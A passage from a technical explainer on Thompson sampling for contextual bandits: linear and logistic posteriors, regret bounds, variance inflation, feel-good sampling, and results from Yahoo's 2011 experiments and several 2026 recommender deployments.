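The favourable theorems depend on linear models or close relatives such as logistic ones. In a linear model, ratings from varied visitors determine the weights, which determine the predictions for everything else. Slivkins and colleagues contrast this with Lipschitz models, which assume only that similar visitors and similar items have similar expected rewards, so ratings for one item reveal little about a very different one. Almost every such problem has a decoy, however varied the visitors are. The decoy keeps an inferior policy's true rewards and assumes that rewards fall as quickly as the model permits for every other choice, so data collected by following that policy can never rule it out.

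Linear models can also fail if visitors don't vary in the relevant features. Suppose one item's reward depends on a weight that affects no other item, as with a new type of video. If the site's estimate of that weight is too low, it may never show the item, however much visitors differ in other respects. Conclusions also depend on how diversity is defined. *Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits with Diverse Contexts* (2020) uses a definition under which its own algorithm can have bounded regret, while a greedy strategy may do poorly in simulations.

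*RIE-Greedy* (2026) notes that it is hard to check in practice whether contexts are diverse enough, and that this accidental exploration may fail when the environment changes. Bietti and colleagues tested only datasets whose patterns stay the same over time. If the greedy rule has stopped recommending an item that later becomes popular, the site will have no new ratings of that item to show the change.

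## Rewards that are linear in the features

A greedy recommender can permanently ignore an item whose reward depends on a weight that affects no other item. Thompson sampling does better because its draws vary most for the weights the data constrain least. With a linear model and Gaussian noise, the posterior has an exact formula, so one can calculate how this exploration works and when it fails.

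### One set of weights for all actions

*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2014) describes each action $i$ in round $t$ by a vector $b_i(t)$ of $d$ features. The action's expected reward is the weighted sum $b_i(t)^\top\theta$, where the unknown weights $\theta$ are the same for every action and every round. On a news site, one feature might be 1 for football articles, and another might be 1 when the article is about football and the visitor is under 25. The context enters through the features, so the same article can have different vectors for different visitors. Because the weights are shared, a click on one football article is evidence about all football articles, including newly published ones.

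The model also covers sites that estimate separate weights for each article. Each article then gets its own block of features, with zeros everywhere else.

In each round the algorithm computes a matrix and an estimate from the record so far:

$$B(t)=I+\sum_{\tau<t}b_{a_\tau}(\tau)\,b_{a_\tau}(\tau)^\top,\qquad \hat\theta(t)=B(t)^{-1}\sum_{\tau<t}b_{a_\tau}(\tau)\,r_\tau .$$

It then draws one set of weights and takes the action that is best under the draw:

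$$\tilde\theta(t)\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\hat\theta(t),\,v^2B(t)^{-1}\right),\qquad a_t=\arg\max_i\, b_i(t)^\top\tilde\theta(t).$$

If the noise has variance $v^2$ and the prior is $\mathcal N(0,v^2I)$, this normal distribution is exactly the posterior. The logarithm of prior times likelihood is quadratic in $\theta$, and completing the square gives $-\frac{1}{2v^2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top B(\theta-\hat\theta)$ plus a constant. The matrix $B$ measures how much data there is in each direction of the feature space, and its inverse measures the remaining uncertainty. For an action with features $b$, the drawn reward has mean $b^\top\hat\theta$ and standard deviation $v\,s$, where $s=\sqrt{b^\top B^{-1}b}$.

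A new reward $r$ for an action with features $b$ changes the estimate to

$$\hat\theta+\frac{B^{-1}b}{1+b^\top B^{-1}b}\,\bigl(r-b^\top\hat\theta\bigr).$$

The last factor is the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. The fraction divides that difference among the weights, changing the most uncertain ones most.

### Directions without data

A least-squares fit solves $\left(\sum bb^\top\right)\theta=\sum b\,r$ for the weights $\theta$. If no action so far has had feature 2, the matrix has no inverse and every value of the second weight fits the data equally well. Many programs then return the solution with the smallest weights, which sets the second weight to 0. A fit with a squared penalty also gives 0. Neither estimate shows that this 0 is based on no data, whereas the posterior for the second weight has mean 0 and still has the full variance of the prior.

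The data can also leave a combination of feature weights uncertain. If every football article so far has been a video, the data determine the sum of the football weight and the video weight but not their difference. The posterior is narrow for the sum and as wide as the prior for the difference.

Suppose action 1 has features $(1,0)$ and action 2 has $(0,1)$, the prior is $\mathcal N(0,I)$ and the noise variance is 1. The site has taken action 1 nine times, with an average reward of 0.5, and has never taken action 2. Then $B$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, so the two weights have posterior means $4.5/10=0.45$ and 0, and posterior variances 0.1 and 1. The first drawn weight minus the second has mean 0.45 and variance 1.1, so Thompson sampling takes action 2 with probability $\Phi(-0.45/\sqrt{1.1})\approx0.33$, while a greedy rule would take action 1.

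After 99 trials of each action, with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.2, the estimates are 0.495 and 0.198 and both variances are 0.01. Action 2 now has only about a 0.02 probability of getting the higher draw, so Thompson sampling has almost stopped exploring.

Suppose an item arrives with a third feature that no earlier item had. It also has feature 2, so its vector is $(0,1,1)$. Its estimated reward is 0.198, the same as action 2's, but its variance is 1.01 instead of 0.01. Its draw beats action 1's with probability 0.38. The site therefore explores again without a reset, and it explores only the new part of the model. If the first visitor to see the item gives a reward of 1, that exceeds the estimate by 0.802. The third weight's estimate rises by 0.399 and the second's by only 0.004, because 99 trials have already made the second estimate precise. The third weight's variance falls by about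 half.

### Low regret on average over the prior

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, bound the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling with the help of upper confidence bounds that the algorithm never computes. Let $f(a)$ be the true expected reward of action $a$, let $a^*_t$ be the best action in round $t$, and let $U_t(a)$ be any upper bound on $f(a)$ calculated from the record. Because Thompson sampling matches probabilities, $a_t$ and $a^*_t$ have the same distribution given the record. So $U_t(a_t)$ and $U_t(a^*_t)$ have the same average, and

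$$\mathbb E[f(a^*_t)-f(a_t)]=\mathbb E[U_t(a_t)-f(a_t)]+\mathbb E[f(a^*_t)-U_t(a^*_t)].$$

The second term is at most zero whenever the upper bounds hold. The first is how far the bound exceeds the true value for the action taken, which in a linear model is at most about $\sqrt{d\ln T}$ times that action's $s_t$. Regret is therefore large only in rounds when the site takes an action it is uncertain about, and those rounds reduce that uncertainty.

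To add up the rounds, note that each trial multiplies the determinant of $B$ by $1+s_t^2$. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the determinant cannot exceed $(1+T/d)^d$ after $T$ rounds, which gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T s_t^2\le 2d\ln\!\left(1+\frac Td\right),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^T s_t\le\sqrt{2dT\ln\!\left(1+\frac Td\right)}.$$

Multiplying by $\sqrt{d\ln T}$ gives Bayesian regret of order $d\sqrt T\ln T$. In general, no algorithm can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor. The bound depends on the number of weights, not the number of actions, so it applies even with infinitely many actions.

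The argument requires the site's prior to be the distribution the true weights are drawn from. Russo and Van Roy show that a wrong prior multiplies the Bayesian regret by at most the largest ratio of the true prior density to the assumed one. That ratio may be small for a single cure rate, but it can grow exponentially with the number of weights. If a site assumes that each weight has variance 1 and the true variance is 1/4, the ratio at zero is $2^d$ with $d$ weights. With 20 weights that is about a million, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

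### Widening the posterior

Agrawal and Goyal bound the fixed-parameter regret. For any fixed $\delta$, they prove that it is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T\ln T$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is worse than the Bayesian bound by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. It holds even if an adversary chooses the feature vectors after seeing the earlier rounds, and the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. It does require an inflated posterior, with

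$$v=R\sqrt{9d\ln(T/\delta)},$$

where $R$ measures the size of the noise. The standard deviation of every draw therefore grows with $\sqrt d$, and the variance with $d$.

The proof differs from the one for independent treatments because a mistake no longer guarantees a fixed amount of information. Trying an action with small features may lose a lot of reward and leave $B$ almost unchanged. Agrawal and Goyal therefore compare each action's shortfall with its $s$. If the shortfall is at most a certain multiple of $s$, the lost reward is small relative to what the site learns, and the sum above limits the total loss from such actions. The remaining actions are clearly inferior given how well the site knows them. The proof must show that the algorithm avoids them often enough, which requires the draw to rate the best action at or above its true expected reward in a constant share of rounds.

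In the worst case, the errors in all $d$ weights combine to make the estimate of the best action's reward too low by about $\sqrt d$ posterior standard deviations. With 20 weights, an ordinary posterior draw is high enough to offset this error about four times in a million. Inflating the standard deviation of the draws by a factor of $\sqrt d$ raises the probability to 16%.

The drawback is a great deal of exploration. In the two-action example with 99 trials each, take $T=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $R=1$. Then $v$ is about 14.8, and action 2 has the higher draw with probability 0.44 instead of 0.02. Reducing this probability to 0.02 would take roughly 220 times as many trials, which is more than the whole horizon.

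Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, interpret inflation as raising the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ below 1, so that each observation counts as only a fraction $\alpha$ of one. With $\alpha$ proportional to $1/d$, they obtain the same $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ rate up to a logarithm, for a wider range of priors and reward distributions. They also prove a lower bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for this choice of $\alpha$, so the extra $\sqrt d$ comes from inflating this much, and a better proof could not remove it.

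Upper-confidence-bound rules achieve regret of order $d\sqrt T$ on every fixed problem, up to logarithmic factors. With a short list of actions, they are easy to run and better supported by theory. But when the actions are all the points of a region bounded by linear constraints, such as every feasible way of dividing a budget, finding the point with the largest upper bound is NP-hard, as Russo and Van Roy point out. Thompson sampling only requires solving an ordinary linear program after each posterior draw. Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026), in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*, keep this advantage and simplify the proof. They pair each inflated draw with its reflection through the estimate and take the action with the highest value under either. This needs only one more linear program per round, but the regret bound still grows as $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

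### A wrong prior and an action that reveals nothing

Inflation might have been needed only to make the proofs work. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, show that this isn't so. They study the algorithm with $v=1$, which assumes that the weights and the noise both have standard normal distributions. When the truth differs from this, they construct problems on which

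$$R(T)\ge\Omega(T)\quad\text{for all } T\le e^{\Omega(d)}.$$

Regret grows in proportion to time for a number of rounds that is exponential in the number of weights. This regret is averaged over the true distribution of the weights, so the failure doesn't depend on one unusual set of values.

One of their constructions uses three fixed actions. Here is a version with 300 weights, all truly equal to 1. Action 1 has the value 0 for every feature, so its expected reward is 0. Action 2 has the value −0.1 for each of the first 100 features and 0 for the rest. Action 3 has the same values for the first 100 features and +0.1 for each of the other 200. The site starts from the prior $\mathcal N(0,I)$ and takes action 2 in the first round with probability 1/4. Suppose it does, and the reward is −10, its expected value.

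| | True expected reward | Estimate after one trial of action 2 | Standard deviation of the draw | Chance of being taken next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9992 |
| Action 2 | −10 | −5 | 0.71 | about 0 |
| Action 3 | 10 | −5 | 1.58 | 0.0008 |

Action 3 shares the features that made action 2 look bad, and the site has no data on the 200 features that make action 3 good. So the site takes action 1, which leaves $B$ and the estimate unchanged because its features are all zero. On average, about 1,300 rounds pass before the site tries action 3, and it loses 10 in each. With 1,200 weights instead of 300, the wait is about eight billion rounds, which is in practice no better than a greedy rule that would never try action 3. With Agrawal and Goyal's inflation, the site would take action 3 about 42% of the time.

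The prior in this example is badly wrong, because it gives action 2's expected reward a standard deviation of 1 around zero when the true value is −10. An analyst might notice this after one round. The other construction is more surprising because it works even when the data contain no noise. The weights come in pairs and really have standard normal distributions. The site tries every weight once, then tries one weight from each pair again, choosing the one with the higher draw. Because the algorithm assumes noise of variance 1, it sets each estimate to half the observed value after one trial and two thirds after two. The weights tried twice tend to be positive, so moving their estimates from one half to two thirds of the true value makes the estimates too high on average, by about 0.054 per pair. If the noise had the assumed variance, errors in the first observations would cancel this bias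 exactly.

From then on, the site chooses between an action worth exactly 0 and one whose reward is minus the sum of all the weights, divided by the square root of the number of pairs. The small biases all push the estimate for the second action downwards. If that action is really worth 1.4, the site initially takes it with probability about 0.62 when there are 200 weights, 0.16 when there are 2,000, and about one in four million when there are 20,000. A mismatch in the noise alone is therefore a weak objection to plain Thompson sampling with a few hundred features, but a prior centred in the wrong place can do serious damage at that size.

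Hamidi and Bayati also find that much less inflation is enough when the best action's features point in varied directions from round to round and the remaining uncertainty isn't concentrated in a few directions. Their modified algorithm checks the second condition as it runs by comparing the largest eigenvalue of $B^{-1}$ with the average eigenvalue. It uses mild inflation while the two are similar and full inflation otherwise. In a simulation with 50 weights and 100 new random actions per round, its regret was much closer to plain Thompson sampling's than to the fully inflated version's.

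Some problems need no inflation. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, prove a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T\ln T$ for unmodified Thompson sampling when the available actions form a smooth, rounded set, such as a ball. On such a set, a small change in the drawn weights changes the chosen action slightly, so the algorithm keeps trying nearby actions and learns from the variation even when its draws are too pessimistic. The set contains no isolated, uninformative action. A fixed list of articles doesn't satisfy these conditions, so the result doesn't establish whether a news site needs inflation.

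### Favouring parameters that predict high rewards

Inflation widens the draws both upwards and downwards. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, instead shifts the posterior towards parameters under which some action has a high reward. His example of the problem has two actions and $N$ candidate models with equal prior probability. Action 1 has an expected reward of 0.5 under every model. Action 2 has an expected reward of 1 under the true model and at most 0.4 under the others.

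The site can't tell the models apart from the rewards of action 1. It takes action 1 and loses 0.5 in each round until it draws the true model, which happens with probability $1/N$ per round. With 1,000 models, the average wait is about 1,000 rounds and the loss about 500. This loss adds little to Bayesian regret, because only one problem in 1,000 has this true model and the wait therefore contributes about 0.5 to the average over the prior.

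Write $f_\theta(x,a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ in context $x$ under parameters $\theta$. Feel-good Thompson sampling draws from

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto P(\theta)\exp\!\left(\sum_{s<t}\Bigl[-\eta\bigl(r_s-f_\theta(x_s,a_s)\bigr)^2+\lambda\min\bigl(b,\ \max_a f_\theta(x_s,a)\bigr)\Bigr]\right).$$

The squared errors are the usual Gaussian likelihood, and $\eta$ controls the weight given to the data. The added term favors parameters under which the best action in each past context has a high expected reward, up to a cap of $b$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 restores ordinary Thompson sampling.

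In the example, the best action is worth 1 under the true model and 0.5 under every other model. Each round multiplies the true model's relative weight by $e^{0.5\lambda}$, even when the reward provides no information. With $\lambda=0.01$, the average wait falls from about 1,000 rounds to 300. With a million models, it falls from a million rounds to about 1,600.

The data limit this optimism. Suppose $\eta=0.25$, $\lambda=0.01$, and a model values the best action at 0.8 when it is worth 0.5. Each time the site takes that action, the added term raises the model's log-weight by 0.003, while the squared error lowers it by 0.0225 on average. For errors below $\lambda/\eta=0.04$, the gain is larger than the loss, so a constant $\lambda$ leaves a small upward bias. The theory therefore uses a smaller $\lambda$ for longer horizons.

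Zhang's analysis begins with an identity that also explains why Bayesian regret doesn't need the extra term. Let $f_*$ be the true reward function and $\theta_t$ the draw. Since $a_t$ is the best action under $\theta_t$, the regret in round $t$ equals

$$\bigl[f_{\theta_t}(x_t,a_t)-f_*(x_t,a_t)\bigr]-\Bigl[\max_a f_{\theta_t}(x_t,a)-\max_a f_*(x_t,a)\Bigr].$$

The first bracket is the prediction error for the action the site takes, so it shrinks as data accumulate. The second is the best reward under the draw minus the best true reward. If the truth comes from the prior, the draw and the truth have the same distribution, and the second bracket averages zero. On a fixed problem it can stay negative for a long time. In the example it is −0.5 in every round before the site tries action 2, while the prediction error is zero. The added term pushes the second bracket upwards. With this term, Zhang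 obtains expected regret of order $d\sqrt{T\ln T}$ for linear models with a fixed parameter, which removes the extra $\sqrt d$.

A bound on expected regret leaves open how bad an unlucky run can be. By Markov's inequality, the regret exceeds 100 times its expected value with probability of at most 1%, which is a very loose limit. Li, Zhao and Gu (2026), in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling*, published the first sharper result in October. They prove that in linear problems, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

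$$R(T)=O\!\left(d\sqrt T\,\log(2T)+\sqrt T\,\log(1/\delta)\right).$$

The penalty for a 1% risk is now an added term proportional to $\log 100\approx4.6$ instead of a factor of 100. The bound covers Zhang's version and another whose extra term depends only on the current context. That term favours parameters under which the current visitor would respond well to at least one action.

The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the accumulated loss. If a quantity $U$ satisfies $\mathbb E[e^U]\le1$, then $U$ exceeds $\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. The hard part is proving this bound on $\mathbb E[e^U]$ when each draw depends on all the earlier noise. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, developed some of the proof ideas under the three researchers' guidance, using stronger assumptions than those of the final theorem. The researchers then simplified and reorganised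 the argument and checked the details.

### Sampling without a Gaussian

Ordinary linear Thompson sampling needs only $B$, the estimate and $d$ standard normal random numbers to produce a draw. This shortcut no longer works with the feel-good term. The action that attains the maximum changes with the weights, and the logarithm of the density has a kink wherever that action changes. The density is therefore no longer Gaussian and can have several peaks. Zhang instead draws from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes many small random steps through the parameter space, guided by the density. In his simulation of a problem with 100 weights, where only the best action gave information about the first weight, the feel-good term reduced regret.

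*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) reports wider tests of the method. The main linear test has five actions, 20 weights and 10,000 rounds. The table gives the average regret over ten runs for two samplers. Both follow the slope of the log-density with added noise, and the second also rejects some steps to correct the error caused by the finite step size.

| Size of the feel-good term, $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
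|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 63 | 63 | 51 | 236 | 613 |
| With correction | 61 | 63 | 64 | 213 | 528 |

Anand and Liaw conclude that feel-good sampling generally does better than ordinary Thompson sampling in linear and logistic problems. These figures offer little support for that in the linear case. A small feel-good term makes hardly any difference with the corrected sampler, and the one visible improvement, from 63 to 51, is only about twice its standard error. A large term multiplies the regret several times. The contexts in this test vary in every direction, so under-exploration may not have been much of a problem. For 20 weights and 10,000 rounds, Zhang's formula gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.017, which is in the range where the term did no harm. This comparison is rough because the effect of $\lambda$ also depends on how heavily the squared errors count.

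## Yahoo's advertisements and news articles

Logistic regression is a common model for clicks because, unlike a linear model, it keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Its posterior has no exact formula, so in 2011 Chapelle and Li, both at Yahoo, tested Thompson sampling with a simple approximation to it, first on display advertisements and then on news articles. They argued that comparisons of bandit algorithms should include Thompson sampling as a standard baseline.

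### One fit, with a variance for every weight

In the advertising problem, a user visits a publisher's page and the system picks an ad to show. Some advertisers pay only for clicks, so the system needs to estimate how likely the user is to click on each ad. The features describe the user, the page, the ad and combinations of these, and they include identifiers for the ad, advertiser, publisher and page. A hash function assigns each feature to one of $2^{24}$ positions, about 17 million, so the system doesn't need a list of all possible features. Occasionally two features get the same position and share a weight.

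Each pair of a context and an ad becomes a vector $x$ of zeros and ones, and the predicted click probability is $p=1/(1+e^{-w^\top x})$, where $w$ contains the weights. Each weight starts with an independent normal prior with mean $m_i=0$ and variance $1/q_i$, where $q_i=\lambda$. When a batch of data arrives, the system updates these numbers as follows:

1. It finds the weights that minimise
$$\frac12\sum_i q_i(w_i-m_i)^2+\sum_j\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_j w^\top x_j}\right),$$
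where $y_j$ is 1 for a click and −1 for no click, and sets each $m_i$ to the new $w_i$.
2. It increases each $q_i$ by $\sum_j x_{ij}^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$.
3. It uses the new $m_i$ and $q_i$ as the prior for the next batch.

The first step is ordinary penalised logistic regression. Its solution is the maximum a posteriori estimate, the highest point of the posterior, and a site that did not explore would compute the same estimate.

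The second step is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution whose logarithm has the same peak location and the same curvature there. Near its peak, the logarithm of a smooth posterior is close to an upside-down parabola, and the logarithm of a normal density is exactly such a parabola. When the curvature is strong, a small change in the weight makes the data much less probable, so the weight is well determined. The variance is 1 divided by the curvature, and for logistic regression each observation adds $x_i^2\,p(1-p)$ to the curvature for weight $i$.

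If $\lambda=1$ and an ad has been shown 1,000 times with a predicted click probability of 1%, the weight for its identifier has $q=1+1{,}000\times0.01\times0.99=10.9$ and a standard deviation of 0.30. A draw one standard deviation above the estimate multiplies the odds of a click by $e^{0.30}$, or about 1.35. The factor is 2.7 for an ad with no showings and 1.03 after 100,000 showings. The posterior narrows slowly because clicks are rare. At a click rate of 1%, 100 showings add about as much to $q$ as four showings at a click rate of 50%.

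Thompson sampling draws each weight from its normal distribution and shows the ad with the highest total under the drawn weights. The greedy rule, which Chapelle and Li call exploit-only, fits and updates the model in the same way but uses the means $m_i$ instead of drawn weights.

This approximation gives each weight its own variance but ignores correlations between weights. If two features always appear together, like football and video in the earlier example, both weights end up with small variances even though the difference between them is unknown. When an ad has only one of the two features, its sampled click probabilities will vary too little. This caused no visible problem in the advertising test, where 95% intervals for the click probability contained the true value 95.1% of the time.

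### Real ads with simulated clicks

Chapelle and Li used real contexts and ads but simulated the clicks, so that every possible choice would have an outcome. The clicks followed a logistic model whose weights were learned from real clicks and then perturbed. About 13,000 contexts arrived each hour. Each context had between 1 and 5,910 eligible ads out of 66,373, with a median of 514. The algorithms started with no data, updated their models every hour, and ran for four days.

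| Rule | Settings tried | Click-rate regret |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | standard deviations multiplied by 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 4.45%, 3.72%, 3.81% |
| LinUCB | margin multiplied by 0.5, 1 and 2 | 4.99%, 4.22%, 4.14% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 | 5.05%, 4.98%, 5.22% |
| Exploit-only | none | 5.00% |
| Random choice | none | 31.95% |

LinUCB is an upper-confidence-bound rule whose margin is a multiple of each ad's standard deviation. Plain Thompson sampling had about a quarter less regret than exploit-only. The results have no error margins, so the difference between 3.72% and 3.81% may mean little. The simulated clicks also follow the same kind of model that the algorithms fit, so the test can't show what problems a wrong model would cause.

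Exploit-only did surprisingly well for a rule that started with no data and never explored on purpose. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing contexts produced some exploration, which can be enough for a greedy recommender to succeed. The changing lists of eligible ads probably helped too, because the rule had to show another ad whenever its top-ranked ad was ineligible. The starting weights of zero may also have contributed, since they correspond to a 50% chance of a click. If most ads are clicked less often than that, showing an ad usually lowers the weights of its features. An ad with untested features then has a higher predicted click rate than similar ads that users have ignored, so the greedy rule shows it.

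Epsilon-greedy gained little from its random choices because their regret averaged 31.95%. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the random rounds alone contributed 0.02 × 31.95%, or about 0.64 percentage points, to the total regret of 5.22%. Regret in the other rounds therefore averaged about 4.7%, which was lower than exploit-only's, but not by enough to offset the regret from the random rounds. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two effects roughly cancelled.

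### Replaying randomised news traffic

For news articles, Chapelle and Li could use real clicks. Over seven days in June 2009, Yahoo recorded more than 34 million visits in which its front page showed an article chosen at random from a pool of about 20. Replay evaluation runs a new rule through such a log one visit at a time. If the rule picks the article that the visitor saw, the evaluator counts the visit and updates the rule based on whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise, the evaluator discards the visit.

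Yahoo's random choice of article didn't depend on the visitor, so the visits that count are a fair sample of what the rule would have encountered on the live site. Replay also works for rules that keep learning, and it needs no inverse-probability weights when the logged choices were uniform. But it discards most of the data. With 20 articles, about one visit in 20 counts, which leaves roughly 1.7 million of the 34 million. The advertising test had an average of 1,364 eligible ads, and with that many only one visit in 1,364 would count, so the test used simulated clicks.

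Chapelle and Li compressed more than 1,000 visitor features into 20, added a constant, and fitted separate logistic weights for each article. They delayed the algorithms' feedback by 10, 30 or 60 minutes. The upper-confidence-bound rules worked well with the shortest delay, but their click rates fell significantly as the delay grew. With a 60-minute delay, Thompson sampling did significantly better than the other rules.

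### Why random choices cope better with late feedback

Until new feedback arrives, a deterministic rule makes the same choice for every visitor with the same context, even if that choice is bad. Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each visitor, so it divides these visitors among the actions that might be best.

Chapelle and Li measured this effect in a simulation with ten items and no contexts. At each step, with probability 0.001, a new item replaces one of the ten, with a success rate drawn from a $\text{Beta}(4,4)$ distribution. The table gives the regret after a million steps, averaged over 100 runs.

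| Steps between updates | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | 24,145 | 25,662 | 37,141 | 226,220 |
| Thompson sampling | 9,105 | 9,049 | 11,550 | 59,256 |

The best of ten such items has an average success rate of about 0.75, and a randomly chosen item averages 0.5. Random choice would therefore lose about 250,000 successes over the million steps, and with the longest delay the upper-confidence-bound rule does only slightly better. A new item arrives about once every 1,000 steps. Because the margin for an item without data is unlimited, the rule chooses one new item for the rest of the interval and can't try any others until a later interval.

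Thompson sampling starts each new item with a uniform prior. If the leading item has a known success rate of 0.75, a draw from a new item's prior beats it a quarter of the time. The leader is still shown at most steps, and several new items can be tested in the same interval. The gap between Thompson sampling and acting on the maximum-likelihood fit would probably be smaller on a site with varied visitors, where a deterministic rule also spreads its choices across items.

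### Narrowing the posterior

In the advertising test, halving the standard deviations gave slightly lower regret than using the posterior as it was. Chapelle and Li also narrowed Beta posteriors, by dividing both parameters by a number $\alpha$ below 1. This leaves the mean $\mu=a/(a+b)$ unchanged, and the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left[\text{Beta}\!\left(\frac a\alpha,\frac b\alpha\right)\right]=\frac{\alpha\,\mu(1-\mu)}{a+b+\alpha}.$$

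The original variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(a+b+1)$, so when there are plenty of data the variance changes by a factor of about $\alpha$. The paper mistakenly gives this factor as about $\alpha^2$. The factor is $\alpha^2$ in the advertising test, because there $\alpha$ multiplied the standard deviations directly. A setting of 0.5 roughly halves the variance of a Beta posterior but quarters the variance of the advertising weights.

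One simulation had ten actions, one with a success rate of 0.5 and the others with 0.48. Over 1,000 runs, narrowing the Beta posterior by setting $\alpha$ below 1 often lowered regret, but in some runs regret became very large. Average regret was also higher in the long run than with the ordinary posterior.

The trial of two treatments shows how a bad run can happen. Suppose A cures 60% of patients but fails the first four who receive it, which has about a 1 in 40 chance of happening. B has a long record with a 50% cure rate. A's posterior is $\text{Beta}(1,5)$, and a draw from it exceeds 0.5 with probability 1/32, so on average about 31 patients receive B before anyone tries A again. With $\alpha=0.25$, the posterior becomes $\text{Beta}(4,20)$, the probability falls to 1/4,096, and the average wait rises to about 4,100 patients.

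Under ordinary Thompson sampling, the average wait for A's first cure is finite. Even with $\alpha=0.5$, that average grows without limit as the trial gets longer. This is because each further failure has a probability of 0.4 and roughly quadruples the wait until A is tried again, instead of doubling it, and 4 × 0.4 is more than 1. Narrowing the posterior can therefore help over a few days of advertising, but it risks occasionally neglecting a good ad for a very long time.

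### Draws that never fall below the mean

When the posterior is symmetric, a posterior draw is as likely to lower an action's score as to raise it. May, Korda and colleagues (2012), in *Optimistic Bayesian Sampling in Contextual-Bandit Problems*, see no benefit in lowering it. If the action with the highest estimate is also very uncertain, a low draw can make Thompson sampling skip it, even though it offers both the best expected reward and a chance to learn. Their optimistic rule scores each action by the higher of its draw and its posterior mean.

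In the treatment trial where A has failed once and B has succeeded once, B's score can then never be lower than 2/3, and the probability that the next patient gets A falls from 1/6 to about 0.07. The name can therefore mislead, because optimism about B reduces exploration of A.

May and colleagues found lower average regret with the optimistic rule than with ordinary Thompson sampling in all their simulations, and the advantage was larger with four actions than with two. They also found that the rule slightly improved the click rate on Yahoo news data, using the same logistic model as Chapelle and Li but only four articles. Chapelle and Li found only a marginal gain in a simulation with ten actions. They suggest that when there are many actions, the action with the highest draw has usually already had its score raised by that draw, so removing the low draws changes little.

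### Live systems in 2026

*Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (Zhu, 2023) says that simple Thompson sampling is popular in commercial systems that choose among a small number of actions. Engineers at several companies published results from such systems in 2026. Most of the live results compare different priors or whole systems, so they don't show how a posterior draw compares with a greedy choice from the same posterior.

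Roblox, a games platform, uses Thompson sampling to choose a thumbnail image for each game, with data that arrive three to seven hours late. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, describe a problem with giving new thumbnails a uniform prior. If the current best thumbnail has a known success rate of 2%, a draw from the uniform prior exceeds that rate 98% of the time, so a new thumbnail gets nearly all the traffic until its first data arrive. Random sampling does little to protect against delay when the prior is this far from realistic values.

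Their solution sets the new thumbnail's prior so that its draw beats the leader's with a chosen probability. They tested probabilities of 3% and 10% for 20 days. The rate at which players started a game and stayed for a minimum time rose by 0.20% and 0.19% respectively. The share of impressions that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1% to 52.1% and 50.6% respectively. The old system discarded all its data whenever a new thumbnail arrived, so some of the gain may come from keeping the data rather than the new prior. Roblox launched the 10% version, partly because developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards and thought the system was neglecting their new images.

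At Naver Webtoon, a comics platform, the actions are readers' comments that might interest someone in a title. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, had a language model estimate each comment's appeal and gave that estimate the weight of 40 impressions in the prior. They compared versions of this method with Thompson sampling under a uniform prior in a four-week live test, with about 595,000 users in each group. A version that adjusted the estimates for the reader's gender raised the click rate by 1.48%, a difference that chance could explain, but the gain for comments with 10 to 49 earlier impressions was 9.51% and statistically significant. Another version, which favoured comments that expressed what was distinctive about a title, lowered the overall click rate by 5.68%.

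The scale of these priors may have limited the gains. The language model was told that a typical comment's click rate was 10% to 30%, but the actual rate under the uniform prior was 1.8%. Half of all comments got 12 or fewer impressions in a week, too few to correct a prior that carried as much weight as 40 impressions.

Meta used Thompson sampling to test 50 versions of an ad. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) divided the first batch of impressions equally, then gave each ad a share of later batches proportional to its posterior probability of being best. The best AI-refined ad had 45.1% higher engagement than the best one written by a person, but this figure doesn't compare rules for choosing ads, and there were 40 AI-refined ads and only ten human ones. More relevant here, the model that ranked the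 ads before the test, using data from past experiments, gave first place to an ad that finished 43rd. Acting on that model's best prediction would have meant running one of the worst ads, although the model was still useful for producing candidates to test.

*From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that LinkedIn built to target marketing in its feed. Its design is the closest to Yahoo's. The system trains a neural network and applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer, which works much like a logistic regression on features that the earlier layers compute. As at Yahoo, the same fitted model can run with or without the random draw. In an eight-week live test, the new system raised the main measure of long-term value by 7.20% over the old one, with a 95% interval from 0.31% to 14.09%. The old system targeted people who were likely to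 respond, while the new one estimates how much an ad would change a person's behaviour, allocates ads under overall budget limits, and can choose to show no ad. Because the test compared the two complete systems, the share of the gain due to sampling is unknown.

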